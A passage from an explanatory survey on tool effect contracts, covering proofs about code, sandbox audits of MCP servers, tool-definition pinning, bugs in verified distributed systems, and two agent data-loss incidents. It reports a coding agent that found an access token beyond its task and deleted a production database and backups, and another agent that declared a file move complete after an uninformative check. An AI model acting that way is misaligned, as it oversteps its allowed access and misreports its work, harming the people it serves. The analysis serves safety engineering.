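Kishor and colleagues give the example of a function that receives a web request and a log, writes the request to the log, and returns an error if something goes wrong. Its summary lists one flow, from the request to the log, so three others must be impossible: from the request to the error, from the log to the error, and from the log to the request. The first two are impossible because the error is always either empty or a fixed text. The algorithm rules out the third by examining the functions that this one calls and finding that the logging function never changes the request.

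Kishor and colleagues tested the method on 97 summaries written by a language model, though it also works on handwritten ones. The summaries covered 2,535 functions in six programs. The algorithm proved the summaries sound for 93% of the functions and found no proof for 5%, though some of those summaries may still be sound. The other 2% passed but used language features that the proof doesn't cover.

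The 93% is less impressive than it looks because, for more than 2,000 functions, the language model wrote the worst-case summary, which is sound for almost any function. The summaries were still useful as a set. On three programs where taint analysis had failed to finish within 30 minutes, it took at most three and a half minutes with the summaries, including the soundness check, and raised no additional false alarms.

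A proof of this kind could show that the PDF converter never sends the document's contents to a network connection, whatever the input. But the proof requires the source code, so it can't show what a remote payment service does. It also assumes that parallel parts of the program don't interfere with each other's memory, and that the program doesn't use certain features, such as direct manipulation of memory addresses. In the tests, Kishor and colleagues relied on ready-made summaries of the programming language's standard library without checking them.

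### Testing a contract by running the tool

A single run can prove a contract false. If the converter tries to contact an outside server, it is not purely local, however complicated its code is. But no run can show what the tool would do with other inputs.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared static and dynamic testing on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser searched the code for risky patterns. The dynamic test ran each server in a sandbox and sent it hostile inputs, while a monitor recorded its file operations, network connections and other requests to the operating system. The static analyser flagged two servers, and the dynamic test flagged all nine.

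The seven servers that static analysis missed were all JavaScript programs, which the analyser doesn't support. It flagged both of the Python servers, so this result doesn't show that running a tool is generally the better test.

The perfect score for the dynamic test is also hard to interpret. Five of the servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although one has outdated packages and another imitates a trusted server's name. The monitor probably reacted to something these servers had in common rather than to their particular flaws. The collection contains no harmless servers, so a test that flagged every server would also have scored perfectly.

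Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tested popular servers that nobody had made vulnerable on purpose. Their system, SandScope, tried to run 91 projects and succeeded with 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. A second, more thorough round worked for 33 of the 35. For these, SandScope compared the network access that the tools' descriptions suggested with what it observed:

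| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions suggest network access | 5 | 14 |
| Descriptions do not suggest it | 4 | 10 |

The four projects in the lower left may have descriptions that contradict their behavior. In one of them, a tool for desktop settings tried to connect to an outside host. But SandScope may have misread some descriptions. The 14 in the upper right are not evidence of false descriptions, because a tool may contact the network only with a valid password or particular arguments. For the same reason, the ten in the lower right may include tools with undeclared network access that these runs did not trigger.

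As a sensible precaution, SandScope also avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write or install something. It therefore never runs an accurately named delete_record, and its tests can't show whether that tool removes more than it should. Testing that tool would require a disposable copy of the database. For a tool that makes real payments, the operator would need a test account from the payment company, and would have to trust that the test service behaves like the real one.

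### When a true contract becomes false

Some of the descriptions that Shi and colleagues found to contradict the code may have been accurate for an older version. Their study examined each server only once, so it can't show how many. Any test result applies only to the version tested, so Kishor and colleagues' summaries, for example, need a new check after every change to the program.

A tool's behavior can change while its name and arguments stay the same. For instance, a converter that used to work locally might start sending documents to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing effect contracts from one version to the next, using changes in the code, the developer's specifications and the network traffic as evidence. The system would flag new disclosures and new changes to data, and someone would decide whether the existing permissions still cover the tool.

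This would also show an operator which proofs to redo. A proof that used the old contract still holds if the new contract requires no more before the call, allows no further changes and guarantees no less. The converter's new version allows an additional data transfer, so any proof that documents stay on the computer fails, but a proof that the converter never deletes the original still holds.

Zhou and Zhang also want contracts to mark uncertain effects, since outsiders often can't inspect a remote service. How an operator should treat such an effect depends on what they are trying to prove. Suppose nobody knows whether delete(r) also removes the copies of record r. The operator has to assume that it may remove them when proving that no record is lost, but that the copies remain when proving that a customer's data is completely gone. The survey sketches these ideas as directions for research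 and doesn't test them.

### What a signature vouches for

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check whether a tool's definition, code or behaviour has changed since they approved it. It recommends that server operators sign their tool definitions and that clients store a hash of each approved definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Rejecting any definition that doesn't match its stored hash is called pinning.

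A valid signature shows who signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the definition is true, so the developer of the "local" PDF converter could validly sign its description. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a system in which providers sign versioned definitions that list the permissions a tool needs. This helps a client notice when a new version lists more permissions, but the services still have to enforce the limits.

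What pinning can detect depends on what the client pins:

| Pinned item | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's definition | a new description or new arguments | new code behind the same definition |
| The installed package | any change to the files in the package | code that the tool downloads when it runs, and changes in the services it calls |

With a remote server, the client can pin only the tool's definition. Pinning an installed package keeps earlier test results relevant, but it also preserves any contradiction that the tests missed.

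A contract can also become false when the tool has not changed. In the backup example, the original contract for delete(r) is true as long as the copies are on a separate disk. If an administrator moves them to the live database's disk, the tool keeps the same code, signature and fingerprint, but the next deletion destroys a copy.

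## Failures from wrong assumptions: three verified systems and two agent data losses

The backup agent lost invoice 17 because the contract for delete(r) was false. An agent can also lose data when the contract is true and available, if it doesn't look the contract up or acts against it. Rewriting a false contract fixes it, but when an agent ignores a true one, something outside the agent has to enforce it.

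### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on false contracts comes from software that people had already proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and comes with machine-checked proofs. The proofs for IronFleet and Verdi are meant to establish linearizability, meaning the servers together behave like one machine handling one request at a time. Chapar's are meant to establish causal consistency, a weaker property under which anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

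The verified code in such a system can reach the network or the disk only through a thin layer of ordinary code, called the shim, which calls the operating system. The proof takes the shim's behaviour as given.

Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, specifications and documentation. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

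| Where the bug was | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

(The paper mentions four bugs in verification tools at one point but lists three, which fits the total of 16.) The team found no protocol bugs, although it searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them.

### A failed call to open

One of the Verdi bugs came from a false contract for open, the system call that opens a file. After every 1,000 events, a Verdi server saves a snapshot of its state to disk and empties its log. When it restarts after a crash, it loads the snapshot and then replays the log. A server that crashed before its first 1,000 events has no snapshot, so the recovery code has to handle a missing file, but it treated every failure of open as a missing file.

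| Result of open | What the recovery code assumed | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| success | the snapshot is there to read | the same |
| failure | no snapshot exists | no snapshot exists, or the system could not open it just then |

Suppose the server crashes just after saving its first snapshot, when the log is empty. As it restarts, the operating system has too many files open, so the call to open the snapshot fails. The server treats the snapshot as missing, starts from an empty state and answers clients as if the 1,000 events had never happened. Fonseca and colleagues produced this outcome in a test. It breaks linearizability, because a client whose write succeeded can later read the value from before the write. After enough new events, the server may also overwrite the old snapshot, making the data loss permanent.

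The proof about the protocol is still valid, but it assumed that the server would recover its saved state, which was false. The call to open did no damage itself, since it only tried to read. The code inferred too much from a failed call, so the postcondition was too strong.

Verdi's developers could have written the correct contract in the right-hand column themselves, because the operating system returns one error code for a missing file and others for a lack of memory or too many open files. The code needed to test the error after the call and stop the recovery unless the error meant "no such file". Checking for a shortage before the call would have been unreliable, because the shortage may begin a moment after the check.

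Several of the other shim bugs have the same form:

| Operation | Assumption | What can happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| recv, which reads from a connection (Verdi) | it returns the whole request | it returns only part | the server crashes |
| write, which adds an entry to the log on disk (Verdi) | the entry is complete or absent | a crash leaves half an entry | the server crashes at every attempt to recover |
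| sending an update over UDP, a simple network protocol (Chapar) | each update arrives once | an update arrives twice | an old value replaces a newer one |

The last of these breaks Chapar's causal consistency. In the test, one client wrote a request, and a second client read it and wrote a reply. The network then delivered an earlier update again, which overwrote the request. A third client could now read the reply but not the request. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold, but UDP does not have those properties.

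Another Chapar bug involved a function for which nobody had written down a correct contract. The server used this function, from OCaml's standard library, to send messages. If a message was too big, the function reported an error but kept the first part in a buffer, where it could become attached to a later message. Servers could then store commands that no client had sent. The library's documentation did not mention this behavior, and its developers confirmed the problem after Fonseca and colleagues reported it. Only the developers, or somebody who read the library's code, could have supplied the missing clause.

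### What the proofs did achieve

The two specification bugs concern what the developers set out to prove. IronFleet's server ignores repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that linearizability, as they understood it, did not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code saying so. An application that relied on exactly-once handling would still have gone wrong if the feature had broken.

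The tool bugs are more alarming, though none of them made the existing servers misbehave. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the line with the error count. If the underlying prover crashed, that line still showed zero errors and the crash message came after it, so the build program would accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

However, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. They also sampled 555 bug reports, filed over one year, for four widely used systems without such proofs. Twelve of the reports concerned protocols, with at least one for each system. Their explanation is that a verified component can break a verified property only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, while a mistake in the shim can cause a failure by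 itself.

They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, added the result about protocols because a passage quoted earlier on the list might be misleading without it. Jones (2017) replied under the same title that the useful comparison would be with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. The study can't settle how that comparison would turn out, but it supports the narrower conclusion that the proofs worked where they applied and the failures came from wrong assumptions.

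The assumptions were also easy to test. The interface code was a few hundred lines in a typical component, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed. The team's testing toolkit, PK, makes the network and the disk misbehave in some of the ways that their real contracts allow, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. That figure overstates how well the toolkit would find new bugs, since its developers built it after finding those 16. But the method would also work for agent tools. A test service could time out, deliver a request twice or return half a reply, and the operator could see what the agent does next.

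### Three files and a missing folder

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though the folder existed, and its moves overwrote all but one of the files.

The reported explanation turns on a contract with two branches. For a command that moves a file f to a destination d, it reads:

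- If d is an existing folder, f ends up inside d under its old name.
- If d is not a folder, f itself takes the name d, and any file that already had that name is lost.

These three separate commands move a.txt, b.txt and c.txt to a destination called archive, next to the folder they are in. The right-hand column applies when no command prompts before overwriting.

| After moving | archive is a folder | archive does not exist at the start |
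|---|---|---|
| a.txt | the folder holds a.txt | a file called archive holds the contents of a.txt |
| b.txt | the folder holds a.txt and b.txt | the file holds the contents of b.txt, and a.txt is lost |
| c.txt | the folder holds all three | the file holds the contents of c.txt, and b.txt is lost too |

With n files, the second branch destroys n − 1 of them, and every command can report success.

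Vanlightly adds in *Remediation* that the agent then listed the original folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete. That check could not reveal the problem, because the original folder is empty in both columns. Listing the destination would have revealed it, but only after the loss.

The files may not have disappeared in this way. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. He quoted a single move command with a wildcard that matches every file. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter reported that Windows refuses such a command when the destination is not a folder, with a message that it cannot move multiple files to a single file. Another pointed out that the agent's later listings showed no leftover file with the folder's name. Vanlightly describes one move command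 per file, which would fit the explanation better, but also notes that the original post is no longer available. The move command can still rename or overwrite a file. Commenters who moved one file to a missing destination saw it renamed. One who moved a file onto an existing file on Windows was asked to confirm, though another said this request does not appear when the command runs from a batch file.

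A correct contract existed for mv, the equivalent command on Linux. GNU's *mv* lists renaming a file and moving files into a folder as separate forms of the command. For Windows, Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation, but commenters who read the page could not find the renaming behaviour on it. Microsoft was in the best position to supply a correct contract for the Windows command.

Checking whether the destination was an existing folder before the first move would have prevented the loss as reported. The command can also do this check itself. On Windows, according to one test in the discussion, adding a backslash to the end of the destination makes a move to a missing folder fail. The -t option of mv also requires the destination to be a folder. In both cases, the command enforces the precondition that the folder exists, even if the agent is wrong about what is on the disk.

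This case is hard to classify as a false contract or an ignored one. The agent may have had the right contract for move but wrongly recorded in its model state that the folder existed. If the command to create the folder returned an error, the agent ignored good evidence. In its message to Gupta, however, the agent suggested that the command had probably failed silently. If so, its contract for creating folders was false, because it treated the absence of an error as success.

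### One volume and its backups

The third loss happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. It kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS. When its credentials didn't work, it searched the local files and found an access token for Railway's API. It then sent a volumeDelete request.

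Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the account of PocketOS's founder. The request took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups attached to its volume, the unit of disk storage that held it. The latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

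The call differed in several ways from what somebody might have expected:

| | A natural expectation | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The volume | production does not depend on it | it held the production database |
| The backups | they outlast the volume | the same call removed them from the customer's reach |
| Time to undo | 48 hours, as in Railway's dashboard | none |
| The token | it works only for managing web domains | it gave access to the whole account |

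The first expectation comes from the agent's written explanation. According to the summary in Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had guessed without verifying and had not checked how volumes were divided between environments such as testing and production. Such an explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes it afterwards from the record of the session and it can be plausible but inaccurate. But it fits the rest of the record, which contains no sign of a lookup before the deletion.

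In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the API had always run any properly authenticated request, which he called "the contract" that automated scripts relied on. The dashboard held deletions for 48 hours, but the API carried them out at once. The token had the widest access Railway offers, and he conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice clear.

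Accounts of the backups differ. The AI Incident Database reports that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion wiped both. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery. Railway did recover the data, as Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it came from. The loss was temporary, but PocketOS could not have restored the database with the information and access it had at the time.

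### A true contract that nobody consulted

volumeDelete already had an accurate written contract. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's loss on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted the interface's documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." According to gu-log, Railway's documentation also stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Together, these statements cover everything that went wrong on 24 April except which database was on the volume.

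Anyone who read only the documentation page on volumes could also have formed a false contract for volumeDelete. The page described the 48-hour window, and the employee had to explain that it applied only to deletions in the dashboard. In its own explanation, the agent did not mention relying on that page, which would have made this a case like Verdi's. Crane reports that it listed explicit safety rules that it had broken. The available evidence suggests that PocketOS lost its database because the agent ignored a true contract, so a better-written one might not have prevented the loss.

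A check before the call could have stopped the deletion. The request included the volume's identifier, so a lookup would presumably have shown which environment the volume belonged to and which service used it. A confirmation prompt would have helped only if a person had to answer it, since an agent that has already decided to delete the volume can also answer "yes".

The check also has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. The agent ran a general-purpose command that sends web requests, rather than a "delete volume" tool that a client could have marked as destructive. The only safe contract for such a command is that it may change anything its credentials allow, so the token set the limit. Railway already offered tokens for a single project, which customers could narrow to a single environment. A token confined to a test environment should have made the call fail, whatever the agent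 had read or ignored. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server instead, because it offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the disk. That removes the route the agent took in April, provided that no older token remains in a file.

Railway has since changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. This protects customers from agents that ignore the documentation and from people who misread it.

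The change also made the old contract false. A successful volumeDelete used to mean that the volume was gone, but now it means that the volume is queued for deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeating a deletion that had already worked, because the interface returned "true" but the volume stayed on the list. The success message did not mention the waiting period. The confusion only wasted some time, but an agent that reports a customer's data erased as soon as volumeDelete returns "true" would now be wrong for two days.
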